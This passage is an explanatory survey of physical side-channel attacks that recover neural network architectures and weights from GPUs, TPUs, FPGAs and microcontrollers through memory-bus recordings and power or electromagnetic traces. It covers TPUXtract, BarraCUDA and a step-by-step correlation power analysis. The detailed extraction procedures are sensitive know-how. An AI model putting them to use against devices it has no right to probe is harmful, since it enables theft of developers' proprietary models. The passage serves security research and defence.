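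Some of these reads never reach the bus, because the GPU keeps recently used data in a cache on the chip. Connections between distant layers are the hardest to guess but the most likely to appear on the bus, because other data have usually pushed the earlier output out of the cache by the time the later layer needs it. In the networks that Hu and colleagues measured, more than 98% of the reads by addition layers went to memory, as did more than half of those by concatenation layers. When they saw no later layer reading an output, they connected it to the next layer in the list.

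### Working out the sizes

The attacker calculates layer sizes starting with the ReLU layers. A ReLU produces one output for each input, and nearly all of its reads reach the bus, so the volume of data it reads gives the number of values it handles. This number is also the output size of the layer before it and the input size of the layer after it. Copies over the PCIe connection give the size of the network's first input and its final output. The estimates were up to 98% accurate for most kinds of layer, but worse for fully connected layers, whose small inputs tend to stay in the cache.

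Each of these estimates is a single number, but the output of a convolution has a height, a width and a number of channels (stacked grids of values). If a layer writes 1,605,632 bytes and each value takes four bytes, the output has 401,408 values, which could be 56 × 56 × 128 or 28 × 28 × 512.

The attacker can narrow this down with the rule that connects the input and output of a convolution:

output height = ⌊(input height + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1

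K is the kernel height, P is the number of rows of zeros added to each edge of the input, and S is the stride, or how far the kernel moves at each step. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The same rule applies to the width.

The number of weights helps too. Leaving out the biases, a convolution has

K × K × input channels × output channels

weights. Suppose the attacker knows that the input is 56 × 56 × 64 and the output is 56 × 56 × 128. A 1 × 1 kernel would need 8,192 weights and a 3 × 3 kernel would need 73,728. If the layer reads 73,728 weights, the kernel must be 3 × 3. With a stride of 1 and one row of zeros at each edge, the rule for the height gives (56 + 2 − 3)/1 + 1 = 56, as it should.

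Even if the attacker knew only the shape of the input, the number of weights would rule out an output of 28 × 28 × 512. K² would have to be 73,728 / (64 × 512) = 2.25, which gives a kernel width K of 1.5, but the width must be a whole number.

Sometimes all of these numbers together still fit more than one solution. Inputs of 56 × 56 × 64 and 112 × 112 × 16 both contain 200,704 values. A 6 × 6 kernel with a stride of 2 and two rows of zeros at each edge would turn the second input into an output of 56 × 56 × 128, and it would also have exactly 73,728 weights. It would need the same number of multiplications too, so timing would probably not help much. The attacker can usually reject this solution because designers rarely use 6 × 6 kernels and the previous layer would have to produce an output of the right shape.

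The GPU's library reads temporary data from memory as well as weights, and the attacker cannot easily tell the two kinds of read apart. Hu and colleagues therefore did not count the GPU's weights in this way. They assumed common kernel sizes and strides and calculated the rest. For ResNet18, this left several possible sets of sizes, all within the same family of networks.

The method recovers a model's architecture but not its weights. Hu and colleagues trained surrogate models with the architectures they extracted, and used the surrogates to make more effective adversarial examples.

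### Recording a real bus

Hu and colleagues ran the networks on an Nvidia K40 graphics card and used Nvidia's profiling software to obtain the figures that a probe would have provided. Their results therefore show what an attacker could do with a good recording, but not how hard it would be to get one. They call bus snooping practical and cheap, and cite earlier work on Microsoft's Xbox as an example of probing such connections. Other researchers have since recorded faster buses.

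Lee and colleagues placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket to copy the signals to an analyser. For the DDR4 memory in their example, the addresses alone amount to 4.47 GiB a second, so an analyser with 64 GiB of memory fills up in about 14 seconds. A single inference would often finish within that time. The analysers they looked at cost $6,500 or $8,000 a month to rent, or $170,000 to buy.

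The price has since fallen a great deal. Chuang and colleagues built an interposer for the newer DDR5 memory for less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. It could observe only one memory channel, and their Intel server needed at least 16, so they modified the operating system to route the data they wanted through that channel. Reconstructing an architecture requires seeing most of the traffic, so one channel would not be enough on a large server, but it might be on a small device that has only one or two.

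AMD plans no mitigation for such attacks because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of its protection (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel (2025) takes the same position.

These experiments used computers with removable memory modules. Many edge devices have memory chips soldered to the board, so an attacker would have to attach probes to very fine wires instead of plugging something into a socket. Devices with the memory and processor in one package may have no exposed wires.

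The cache is another obstacle because it keeps some requests off the bus. Lee and colleagues tried to identify the words that a server was looking up in a database held in memory. They recovered 34% of the words from the bus at first, and 82% after they used their control of the operating system to force more of the requests out of the cache. They ran each test only once because they had limited access to the analyser. A neural network small enough to stay on the chip probably produces little traffic to record, while larger models have to keep fetching their weights from memory.

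Many edge devices also lack the PCIe connection that Hu and colleagues rely on. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) notes that phones and embedded systems often have the GPU on the same chip as the main processor. On these devices, the messages that mark the start and end of each operation stay inside the chip. An attacker might still find the boundaries from the memory traffic, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

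### When the connection carries readable data

If a device has an unencrypted PCIe connection, the attacker can also record the weights, much as Treff did over a USB cable. Zhu and colleagues attached a commercial analyser to the PCIe connections of three Nvidia graphics cards. The main processor sends the GPU both the weights and the programs to run. Zhu and colleagues first ran known models to learn which program belonged to which kind of layer. They could then look up the layers of an unknown model instead of estimating them from traffic volume and timing.

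Only 1% to 2% of the recorded packets were useful, and many arrived out of order. Even so, one recorded inference was enough to rebuild each of the three test models in 5 to 17 minutes. The copies had exactly the same accuracy as the originals on 10,000 test images. The largest model had about 15 million weights.

The recorder's memory limited the size of the models it could capture. It could hold 4 GB of traffic in each direction, and a roughly 500 MB version of VGG16 produced slightly more than that. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a recorder with 64 GB, or several recorders that each cover a different part of the network. An attacker would need one of these setups for the language models that now run on some edge devices, because those models can take up several gigabytes.

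*CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting models on GPUs, still treats this attack as a threat. According to the paper, the attack is easier because software usually stores the weights in large, continuous blocks and because the attacker expects the layers to arrive in the same order as in the network.

### Chips built for neural networks

An accelerator usually follows a more regular plan than a GPU, so its traffic is easier to interpret. Hua and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018, a year before Hu and colleagues published their work on GPUs. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the attack step by step.

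Hua and colleagues also used reads that follow writes to find where one layer ends and the next begins. They then sorted the memory into three kinds of region: weights, which the chip only reads; inputs, which it reads at the start of a layer; and outputs, which it mostly writes. Because each kind of data occupied a continuous block, they could estimate its size directly and use equations like those above to find the possible kernels, strides and padding. They then measured how long each layer took and rejected configurations that would have needed too many or too few multiplications for that time.

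For AlexNet, an early image classifier, this left 24 possible architectures. As *Neural ORAM* explains, the attacker can then train each one and keep the one that performs best. This is feasible with so few candidates, and it avoids the statistical guesswork that a GPU requires. But the attack depends on the accelerator's orderly use of memory. On a GPU, the attacker would first have to work out which of hundreds of operations belong to the same layer.

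Hua and colleagues also learned something about the weights, because some accelerators save time and memory by not storing zeros. On such a chip, the amount of data written shows how many of a layer's outputs are above zero. Suppose the attacker sends in an image that is zero everywhere except for one pixel with the value x. A neuron that receives this pixel computes wx + b, and its ReLU output switches between zero and a positive value when

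x = −b / w

The attacker can find the value of x at which the output switches by repeatedly halving the search range. If the output switches at x = 0.4, then w is −2.5 times b. The attacker learns the ratio of each weight to the bias but not the actual values. According to Isakov and colleagues, memory traces reveal the weights only if the accelerator uses a data-dependent shortcut of this kind. A chip that writes every zero would still reveal the network's architecture.

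Chips that skip zeros can also leak the size of a kernel. At the edge of an image, part of the kernel extends past the border and contributes nothing to the result. *SparseLock* (2023) describes an attack that uses this "boundary effect". The number of non-zero values differs between the edge and the middle of a layer's output, by an amount that depends on the kernel's size. The attack, which *NeuroPlug* (2024) calls HuffDuff, also uses timing.

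*Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) examines traffic between the parts of an accelerator. The attacker monitors an unprotected bus between the controller and the accelerator's shared buffer, or reads similar figures from the chip's performance counters. The attacker must already know how many computing units the accelerator has, how fast its internal connections are and how it distributes the work. These details may be public for a common chip, but they would be harder to find for one that a manufacturer designed for its own products.

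Hiding the addresses too would not be enough to protect the architecture. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) assumes that both the data and the addresses are encrypted, so the attacker sees only how busy the memory connection is from moment to moment. In tests on six image classifiers, changes in traffic still leaked the boundaries between layers and the layers' dimensions.

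Nearly all of this work concerns convolutional networks for images. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that side-channel research had left transformers, the architecture behind current language models, largely unexplored. Hu and colleagues say their method can learn additional kinds of layer, but they did not test it on a transformer. Their claim seems plausible, since the method needs only examples of the operations and the order in which they usually occur.

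An attacker may also be able to observe memory activity without touching any wires, since *ModelSpy* (2026) reconstructs neural network architectures from electromagnetic signals that vary with a GPU's memory activity.

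## What do power use and electromagnetic signals reveal about a model's structure?

A chip represents each 0 or 1 as a low or high voltage on a tiny wire. To change a 0 to a 1, it has to charge the wire, which takes a short pulse of current from the power supply. A wire that keeps its value takes almost none. The chip's power use is therefore roughly

P ≈ α · C · V² · f

where C is the capacitance of the wires (how much charge they take), V is the supply voltage, f is the number of clock cycles per second, and α reflects how many of the wires switch in each cycle. C, V and f usually stay about the same during an inference, so changes in power use mostly come from changes in α.

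The same pulses of current create a changing magnetic field around the chip. Mohammadi and colleagues note that the resulting signals correlate strongly with the switching, so an attacker can observe a chip's activity without touching its wires.

The number of wires that switch depends mostly on what the chip is doing. Far more wires switch when the chip performs thousands of multiplications at once than when it waits for data. The values of the weights have a much smaller effect. An attacker can therefore often see a network's structure in one recording, but usually needs many recordings to recover a single weight.

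### What a trace looks like

An attacker can measure power use by putting a small resistor in the supply line and recording the voltage across it. The experiment in *Leaky Nets* (2021) used a 10-ohm resistor on a microcontroller, so each extra milliampere added 10 millivolts. An electromagnetic probe is typically a small coil in which the changing field produces a voltage. The resistor captures the whole chip's power use, while a small probe mainly picks up signals from the area beneath it, so the attacker first has to find a good spot. Treff searched Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 in quarter-millimetre steps, which took 6,240 measurements.

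Treff also measured the stick's power use with a cheap oscilloscope and a resistor soldered into a USB extension cable. The network had two convolutions, each followed by a pooling layer, and then two fully connected layers. In the trace of one inference, each convolution appeared as a peak, and the second peak was higher because that layer required more computation. Treff ran shortened versions of the network and added the layers back one at a time to find out which layer caused which part of the trace. The last layer was so small that it was hardly visible, but adding it made the trace end later.

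Simple power analysis means reading a secret directly from one or a few traces. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with RSA encryption. In a straightforward implementation, the chip squares a number for every bit of the secret key and also multiplies if the bit is 1. Squaring and multiplying look different in a trace, so an attacker can read the key from the sequence.

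Attackers use statistical methods such as correlation power analysis (CPA) to look for differences too small to see in one trace, and may need millions of traces to do so. Many attacks on a network's structure instead use a classifier, which the attacker trains on many traces from a profiling device. The attacker may then need only one trace from the target.

### Microcontrollers

A simple microcontroller performs one operation after another, so its traces are the easiest to read. From the traces of an 8-bit chip and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, Batina and colleagues recovered the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer and the activation function, which a neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Their published paper, *CSI NN* (2019), describes the Cortex-M3 as common in wearables and surveillance cameras.

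Timing revealed much of this structure. More neurons take longer to compute, and ReLU needs less computation than functions that use exponentials and divisions. Two of those functions, sigmoid and tanh, take about equally long, but Horváth, Lauret and colleagues report that later researchers could distinguish them by their power use.

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attack did not identify the kernel sizes, strides or padding of convolutional layers. It also required removing the chip's packaging, according to *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024). *Like an Open Book?* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) later used simple power analysis on 32-bit microcontrollers, after studying how a widely used ARM software library carries out each kind of layer. *TPUXtract* notes that this attack did not recover strides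 or padding either, and that nobody had tested it on deep networks.

Structure can stay visible even when a developer protects the weights. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) tests a defence that performs a neuron's multiplications in random order, so an attacker can't tell which weight the chip is using at a given moment. The attacker could still read the number of neurons per layer by eye, because shuffling the multiplications does not change their number.

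### Programmable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits a developer can rearrange for a particular task. Some FPGA designs process a network one layer at a time. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues recount that in 2020 Yu and colleagues used simple power analysis to identify the layer types of a binarised network on an FPGA, and worked out the remaining settings from those types.

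Dataflow accelerators instead give every layer its own circuits. While the last layer works on one image, the first is already working on a later one. The trace shows all the layers at once, so it no longer divides into one segment per layer.

Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, attacked a design of this kind. They tried to find how many computing units worked in parallel and how many bits the accelerator used for each number, rather than recover the layers. An attacker needs both facts to recover weights, and most earlier attacks assumed the attacker already knew them.

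The test network recognised handwritten digits and had five main layers. The researchers built it in eight versions, combining four degrees of parallelism with either 4-bit or 6-bit numbers, and recorded 800 traces of each. They used 5,120 of the 6,400 traces to train classifiers and the other 1,280 to test them. Each trace contained about 129,000 measurements. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduced these to a few dozen numbers that captured most of the variation. Separate classifiers then estimated the degree of parallelism and the number of bits.

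The best classifier, a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote), correctly identified the parallelism in 99.7% of single traces and the number of bits in 93.7%. Averaging four traces raised the overall accuracy to 99.96%, even though each trace came from a different, unknown input. The analysis took about 0.4 seconds for one trace and 0.8 seconds for four, after about 20 seconds of preparation. An existing method for extracting features from traces took about 110 seconds for one trace, after over 4.6 hours of preparation.

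These are good results for a rather narrow task. The classifiers only had to choose among eight versions of one network, and all layers within a version had the same parallelism and number format. Lomet and colleagues also assumed the attacker knows the network and the software that generated the accelerator.

The sensor was an extra circuit on the same FPGA. It measured small changes in how fast signals travelled, which depends on the supply voltage. This method suits an attacker who shares an FPGA with the victim. Someone holding a finished product might not be able to add such a circuit, and the experiment does not show how well an external probe would work.

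### Graphics processors in small devices

GPUs also carry out many operations at once, though they usually finish one layer before starting the next. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues tried to identify which of 15 well-known image networks was running on Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots, cameras and similar devices.

Researchers made eight copies of each network, giving each copy different random weights. They trained a classifier on traces from five copies and tested it on the other three. It identified the network correctly for 99% of 900 single traces, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Changing the weights evidently had little effect on a trace's overall shape.

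The researchers could also distinguish the networks by eye. Three versions of DenseNet produced similar patterns of different lengths. NASNet took about as long as one version of EfficientNet, but its signal repeatedly dropped almost to zero. MobileNetV2 ran more slowly than the original MobileNet on this GPU, although its designers had found it faster on a phone. Published speeds would therefore not have been a reliable guide, and an attacker has to make recordings on the same kind of hardware as the target.

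The experiment was easier than a real attack in several ways. The researchers slowed the GPU to 76 MHz, used the same device for training and testing, and had the device signal on one of its pins just before each inference. The classifier also had only 15 networks to choose from, so it would have misidentified any other network.

### TPUXtract: recovering an unknown network layer by layer

Kurian and colleagues developed TPUXtract to recover networks that the attacker has never seen. They targeted Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices whose internal design Google has not published. They used a Coral Dev Board, a small computer that contains the chip.

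The researchers first removed the board's fan and heat sink and scanned the chip with an electromagnetic probe at 100 positions. The strongest relevant signal was at 500 MHz, which they took to be the chip's clock frequency. If the chip has a grid of 64 × 64 multipliers, as earlier work had assumed, and each performs one multiplication and one addition per cycle, this frequency gives about 4.1 trillion operations a second, close to the 4 trillion that Google states.

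The main difficulty is that a layer's signal also depends on the layers before it. Kurian and colleagues recorded signals from two networks with identical pooling layers, one after a convolution with 8 kernels and the other after a convolution with 32. The pooling layers' signals were very different because the second layer had four times as many channels to process. A classifier trained to recognise pooling layers would need examples for every possible combination of earlier layers.

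The researchers considered the following settings for each layer:

| Layer type | Settings considered | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 9 numbers of kernels, 6 kernel sizes, 2 strides, 2 kinds of padding, 2 activation functions | 432 |
| Depthwise convolution (each kernel handles one channel) | 6 kernel sizes, 2 strides, 2 kinds of padding, 2 activation functions | 48 |
| Pooling | 6 window sizes, 2 strides, 2 kinds of padding, 2 types | 48 |
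| Fully connected | 1 to 1,000 neurons, 5 activation functions | 5,000 |

A single layer has 5,528 candidates, but two layers have more than 30 million combinations. Kurian and colleagues avoid this growth by recovering the layers one at a time, in order. They build a small network for each of the 5,528 possible first layers, run it on the TPU and record its signal as a template. The template that best matches the victim's trace identifies the first layer. They then build 5,528 networks that start with this layer and differ only in the second. Each layer adds 5,528 recordings, so two layers take 11,056. Since the earlier layers are already correct, each candidate layer receives an input of the right size.

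To compare a template with the victim's trace, they use the correlation coefficient

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

where the a's are the measurements in the template, the b's are those in an equally long stretch of the victim's trace, and ā and b̄ are their averages. The result is 1 if the two signals rise and fall in perfect proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Kurian and colleagues slide each template along the trace one measurement at a time. The highest correlation shows both which candidate is correct and where the layer begins.

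In a version of MobileNet V1, for example, the best match for the first layer was a convolution with eight 3 × 3 kernels and a stride of 2. With that layer fixed, the next search found a depthwise convolution that began 72 measurements after the first layer ended. The search continues while more than 5,000 measurements remain, since a layer typically spans 6,000 to 10,000.

The attack needs only one trace for each template. It doesn't need the victim's weights, its training data or its outputs.

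### How accurate TPUXtract is, and what it assumes

Kurian and colleagues tested TPUXtract on 18 networks that recognise images, find objects or estimate people's poses. On average, it recovered 99.91% of the settings. It made no mistakes on 14 of the networks and only small ones on the other four. In MobileNet V2, for example, it got one of 308 settings wrong, finding 963 neurons in a fully connected layer that had 965. If this was the output layer, an attacker who can see the outputs could correct the number by counting them.

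The accuracy figure does not measure whether an attacker can identify all the connections between layers. Seventeen of the networks contain layers that add or join the outputs of two earlier layers. TPUXtract can detect these layers, and one of their inputs is the layer just before, but the signal looks the same whichever earlier layer supplies the other input. In the tests, Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker guesses these connections correctly. A wrong guess does not affect the recovery of later layers' settings, but the copy would be connected wrongly. An attacker recording the memory bus may be able to see the connections directly, as Hu and colleagues did with data from a GPU.

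Kurian and colleagues found a way to identify the missing input to a layer that adds two outputs. They set the weights and biases of the layer known to supply one input to zero, did the same to one possible second layer at a time, and checked whether the addition produced a weaker signal. The method did not work for layers that join two outputs, because joining only copies numbers. It also requires changing the victim's model. They suggest doing this with faults or carefully chosen inputs, but did not try either on the target.

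The published list of candidates contains kernels from 2 × 2 to 7 × 7, but MobileNet also relies on 1 × 1 kernels. The researchers say an attacker can add any setting to the list, and they presumably did so for some of the tests. A longer list would take longer to search.

Recovering one layer takes about three hours, nearly all of it spent recording templates. At that rate, the 28 layers of MobileNet V1 would take three and a half days, and the largest test network, with 242 layers, about a month. This is slow but feasible for someone who owns the device and wants a valuable model. Trying the most likely settings first would save time. If the attacker has another device that produces the same signals, they need the victim's device only for the initial recording.

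The requirement for matching signals may be the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. Kurian and colleagues assume that the attacker can run both the unknown network and thousands of known ones on the same set-up. They do not report testing templates from one board against the victim's trace from another. Small differences between chips or in probe position could lower the correlations.

The attacker must also know which software runs the model and be able to load other models. This is easy on a development board, but the manufacturer may have locked a finished product. TPUXtract is therefore most useful when the attacker cannot copy the model but can buy the same chip and program it.

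### What stays ambiguous

Layers with different kernel shapes can require almost the same number of multiplications. On a 224 × 224 image, with a stride of 1 and no padding, a 1 × 4 kernel needs 198,016 multiplications and a 2 × 2 kernel needs 198,916, a difference of less than 0.5%. When Horváth, Lauret and colleagues recorded both on an FPGA in 2024, the traces looked almost the same apart from a slight difference in timing.

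An attacker who assumed that all kernels are square, as the attacks in the researchers' survey did, would probably have chosen the wrong one. But two layers that need the same amount of work can sometimes be told apart. On a 28 × 28 image, a 3 × 4 kernel and a 4 × 3 kernel both need exactly 7,800 multiplications, yet the researchers could distinguish their traces. Allowing for non-square kernels therefore makes the search longer but does not make it hopeless.

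The sizes of neighbouring layers also have to fit together. Maia and colleagues used this constraint in an earlier attack on desktop GPUs. They estimated each setting from the magnetic signal, then looked for the consistent set of values closest to their estimates. This method can correct a slightly wrong size, but it can't distinguish between two architectures that are both consistent.

Parallel execution and compilers make the signal harder to interpret. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues note that an attacker often cannot simply count the layers in traces from GPUs and FPGAs. Before a network runs on a Jetson, Nvidia's software may merge several layers into one operation. It also tries different ways of computing each layer and keeps the fastest, so a new version of the software can change the trace even if the network stays the same. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues warn that their attack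 is specific to the version they used.

The attacker recovers the operations the chip performs, which may differ from the layers the developer designed. In Treff's experiment, Intel's software turned the fully connected layers into convolutions, so the two kinds of layer looked alike. The Edge TPU does not support one of the activation functions in the original networks, and its software apparently replaced that function with a variant of ReLU. These differences matter little to an attacker who wants a working copy, because the copy only has to behave like the device.

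### When the architecture is already public

Horváth, Lauret and colleagues think a deployed product is more likely to use a common architecture than a custom one, so the attacker may only need to recognise which one it is. A classifier can do that from one trace, and the product's documentation may name the architecture. The input and output layers may still differ, since their sizes depend on the task.

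All 18 networks in the TPUXtract tests were publicly available, but the method did not use this fact, so the tests show that it can recover a network without prior knowledge of that network. An attacker facing one of those 18 would save days by first comparing the trace with recordings of known networks, so the full search is worthwhile mainly for custom designs.

If the developer has also kept the published weights, the attacker can download the entire model and use it as a substitute. More often, the developer has trained the network on private data, so the attacker still lacks the weights. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) propose a defence for weights on the Edge TPU and assume that the attacker already knows the architecture.

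## How are individual weights recovered from such signals?

An attacker who knows the network's architecture knows where every weight belongs but not its value. To find the values, the attacker can use correlation power analysis (CPA), which compares many traces with predictions. CPA works the same way on power and electromagnetic traces.

### Predicting the signal

The attacker needs a leakage model, a formula that predicts how strongly the signal responds to the data. The two usual formulas count bits. The Hamming weight of a number is how many ones it has in binary, so 9 (1001) has a Hamming weight of 2. The Hamming distance between two numbers is how many of their bits differ, so the distance between 9 and 12 (1100) is 2.

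A chip draws current mainly when bits switch. When it overwrites a number in a register (a small store inside the processor), the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that differ between the old and new values, therefore predicts the signal. If the old value was zero, this distance equals the Hamming weight, the number of ones in the new value. This case is common on microcontrollers. Batina and colleagues explain that these chips reset the wires that carry data to zero before every instruction, so only the wires that carry a one switch.

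The prediction only has to rise and fall with the signal, so it doesn't matter that neither formula gives the power in watts. The correlation coefficient r, often called Pearson's correlation, measures how closely the prediction follows the signal. Kurian and colleagues used the same coefficient to match templates with a trace, but in CPA the a's in the formula are the predictions, one for each trace, and the b's are the signal at the same moment in each trace.

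CPA works only if one of these simple formulas is roughly right. Profiled attacks such as *Guess My Weight* avoid that assumption.

### Correlation power analysis step by step

The usual target is the running total inside a neuron, zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢxᵢ + zᵢ. The attacker knows the inputs x and has already worked out the earlier weights, so wᵢ is the only unknown. The attack goes as follows:

1. Run the network on many known inputs and record a trace each time.
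2. Take one possible value of the weight and calculate what the new total would have been in every run.
3. Turn each total into a predicted signal with the leakage model.
4. Correlate the predictions with the measured signal, separately at each moment in the trace.
5. Repeat this for every possible value, and keep the one with the highest correlation.
6. Use the recovered weight to calculate the total, and go on to the next weight.

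The attack is feasible because the attacker can recover the weights one at a time. A 3 × 3 kernel of 8-bit weights takes 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses. An attacker who looked only at the kernel's final output would have to guess all nine weights together, with 2⁷² possible combinations.

Suppose the true weight is 3, the attacker uses the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the signal is the Hamming weight of the product, without noise. The table shows each product in decimal and binary, with its Hamming weight in brackets.

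| Input | Guess 3 (correct) | Guess 5 | Guess 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 = 11 (2) | 5 = 101 (2) | 6 = 110 (2) |
| 3 | 9 = 1001 (2) | 15 = 1111 (4) | 18 = 10010 (2) |
| 5 | 15 = 1111 (4) | 25 = 11001 (3) | 30 = 11110 (4) |
| 7 | 21 = 10101 (3) | 35 = 100011 (3) | 42 = 101010 (3) |

The attacker measures 2, 2, 4 and 3. Guess 3 predicts exactly these values, so its correlation is 1. Guess 5 predicts 2, 4, 3 and 3. The averages are 2.75 for the measurements and 3 for the predictions, so the top line of the formula for r is

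(−0.75)(−1) + (−0.75)(1) + (1.25)(0) + (0.25)(0) = 0

The correlation is therefore 0, and the attacker can reject 5.

Guess 6 is harder to rule out because it predicts the same four values as guess 3. Doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end, so 6, 12 and 24 all tie with 3, and more traces would not separate them. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues note that such ties make convolutions harder to attack, and that using the Hamming distance between successive totals can help.

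The tie disappears if the chip adds the product to an earlier total. If that total is 1, guess 3 gives 4, 10, 16 and 22, whose Hamming weights are 1, 2, 1 and 3. Guess 6 gives 7, 19, 31 and 43, whose Hamming weights are 3, 3, 5 and 4. The two sets of weights have a correlation of about −0.09, so the attacker can easily tell them apart. The Hamming distances from the old total separate the guesses equally well: they are 2, 3, 2 and 4 for guess 3, and 2, 2, 4 and 3 for guess 6. An attacker can therefore break the tie for a neuron's first weight by guessing its first two weights together, which takes 65,536 guesses if each has 8 bits.

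Real traces contain noise, and noise produces correlations by chance. A guess unrelated to the signal typically reaches a correlation of about 0.1 over 100 traces, but only about 0.01 over 10,000. If the correct guess has a correlation of 0.02, an attacker could not find it with 100 traces but probably could with 100,000. Guesses close to the true weight take more traces to reject because they predict similar totals.

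### Microcontrollers

Batina and colleagues also used CPA to recover weights from the 8-bit chip and the Cortex-M3 from whose traces they had worked out the network's structure. The attacker feeds in random inputs and records the electromagnetic signal, without needing the training data. The researchers expected that better antennas would let the attack work without opening the chips' packaging, but did not test this.

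The weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers, each with about 4.3 billion possible bit patterns. The researchers reduced the search in two ways. In one, they assumed every weight lay between −5 and 5 and tried values 0.01 apart. In the other, they guessed only the first seven bits of the fraction, which left 128 candidates, and set the remaining fraction bits to zero. They recovered the sign and exponent in a similar way.

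The shorter search returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. An error this small barely changes the network's behavior, whereas one wrong bit makes an encryption key useless, so weights are easier to steal than keys in this respect.

The researchers used 1,000 traces in their tests on the 8-bit chip and needed about twice as many on the Cortex-M3. They also used CPA to find where one layer ended and the next began, which was hard to see in the trace. They attacked the same neuron twice, once assuming that it received the current layer's inputs and once assuming that it received that layer's outputs. The wrong assumption gave a lower correlation.

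One of the networks recognised handwritten digits and had four hidden layers of 200 neurons each and nearly 279,000 weights. The recovered copy classified 98.15% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.16% for the original, and its weights were off by about 0.0025 on average.

Recovering the weights of a small convolutional network with 8-bit weights took more traces. When the chip stored a product as a longer integer, the correct weight had a correlation of only about 0.1, and identifying it took around 50,000 traces. When the chip converted the product to 8 bits, the correlation rose to about 0.34 and 10,000 traces were enough. The copied network was 78.11% accurate, compared with 78.47% for the original.

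These results came from simple microcontrollers, which are the easiest targets, and the Cortex-M3 ran at only 84 MHz. Later attacks recovered 8-bit weights from FPGAs that performed several multiplications at once and mostly ran at around 25 MHz.

### BarraCUDA: weights from a graphics processor

GPUs run much faster and have hundreds of threads (separate sequences of instructions) in progress at a time. Physical attacks on them had recovered architectures but no weights until *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from Nvidia's Jetson Nano and its successor, the Jetson Orin Nano.

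These attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture, has a profiling device, and can open the target, remove its heat sink and record its signals for days while it processes known inputs. For 8-bit weights, the attacker must also be able to choose the inputs.

The attacker then has to find out the order in which the GPU adds the products, because a prediction based on the wrong order would not match the signal. Nvidia does not publish the source code for the software that runs the network, so Horvath and colleagues worked backwards from the compiled program. They found that the two number formats lead to quite different attacks.

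With 16-bit floating-point weights, one instruction computes two products but adds them to two separate totals. Each step adds one product, and so one unknown weight, to each total, as in the textbook attack. With 8-bit weights, one instruction computes four products and adds them all to the same total, so the attacker would have to guess four weights together, with 2³² combinations. To avoid this, the attacker needs control over the inputs. If three of the four inputs are zero, their products are zero too, and the change in the total depends on a single weight.

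### Finding the right place and moment

A trace of the first layer on the Jetson Nano contained 400,000 measurements, and any one weight affects very few of them. To find those few, Horvath and colleagues recorded two sets of traces on the profiling device. They kept the target weight fixed in one set and gave it a new random value for each trace in the other. Everything else stayed the same. At each moment in the trace, they then calculated

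t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average signals in the two sets, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces. If the weight has no effect at that moment, the averages should be about equal and t should be small. The researchers treated a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a likely leak. For the first weight, 30,000 traces revealed one about 25,000 measurements into the trace.

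The test shows that the signal depends on the weight but does not recover the weight. It usually needs far fewer traces than an attack does.

Horvath and colleagues also used the test to position the probe. On the Jetson Nano, they could recover weights from a point on the chip's surface, but they chose a spot between two capacitors in the power-supply circuit because it was easier to find. On the Orin Nano, the same probe picked up nothing from the GPU over the chip, but it got a usable signal near the capacitors.

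The GPU's clock was unstable and its thread timing varied, so the same operation did not always appear at the same place in a trace. The researchers first stretched and compressed the traces to align them along their whole length. This was good enough to find the leaks but weakened them, so for the attack itself, they shifted each original trace until the part they needed lined up.

### What BarraCUDA recovered

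Horvath and colleagues mainly targeted a version of EfficientNet, a widely used image classifier, with random instead of trained weights. They considered only values between −5 and 5 for the 16-bit weights, which left 35,330 candidates for each. Qaiss and colleagues have since re-examined the use of random weights.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
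| GPU clock speed | 920 MHz | 625 MHz |
| Time to record the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Calculation for each weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
| Convolutional layers attacked | First two | First |
| Parameters reported as recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

The figures in the last row are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which describes extracting one kernel from each layer and shows results for a few individual weights. Recovering 9,564 parameters at six minutes each would take about 40 days of continuous calculation, though an attacker could divide the work among several graphics cards.

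The attacker does not have to record new traces for every weight, because all the neurons in a fully connected layer receive the same inputs and one set of recordings can serve for all of them. In a separate test, Horvath and colleagues attacked such a layer, with 512 neurons and 784 inputs, on the Orin Nano. Recovering an individual weight again took about 300,000 traces on average.

Processing several images at once offered little protection. With batches of 16 images, the first layer used 7,232 threads instead of 512, but 500,000 traces were still enough. The GPU can run only a limited number of threads at a time, so most of the additional work came later in the trace instead of adding noise. Batching did lengthen the recording and alignment to five days.

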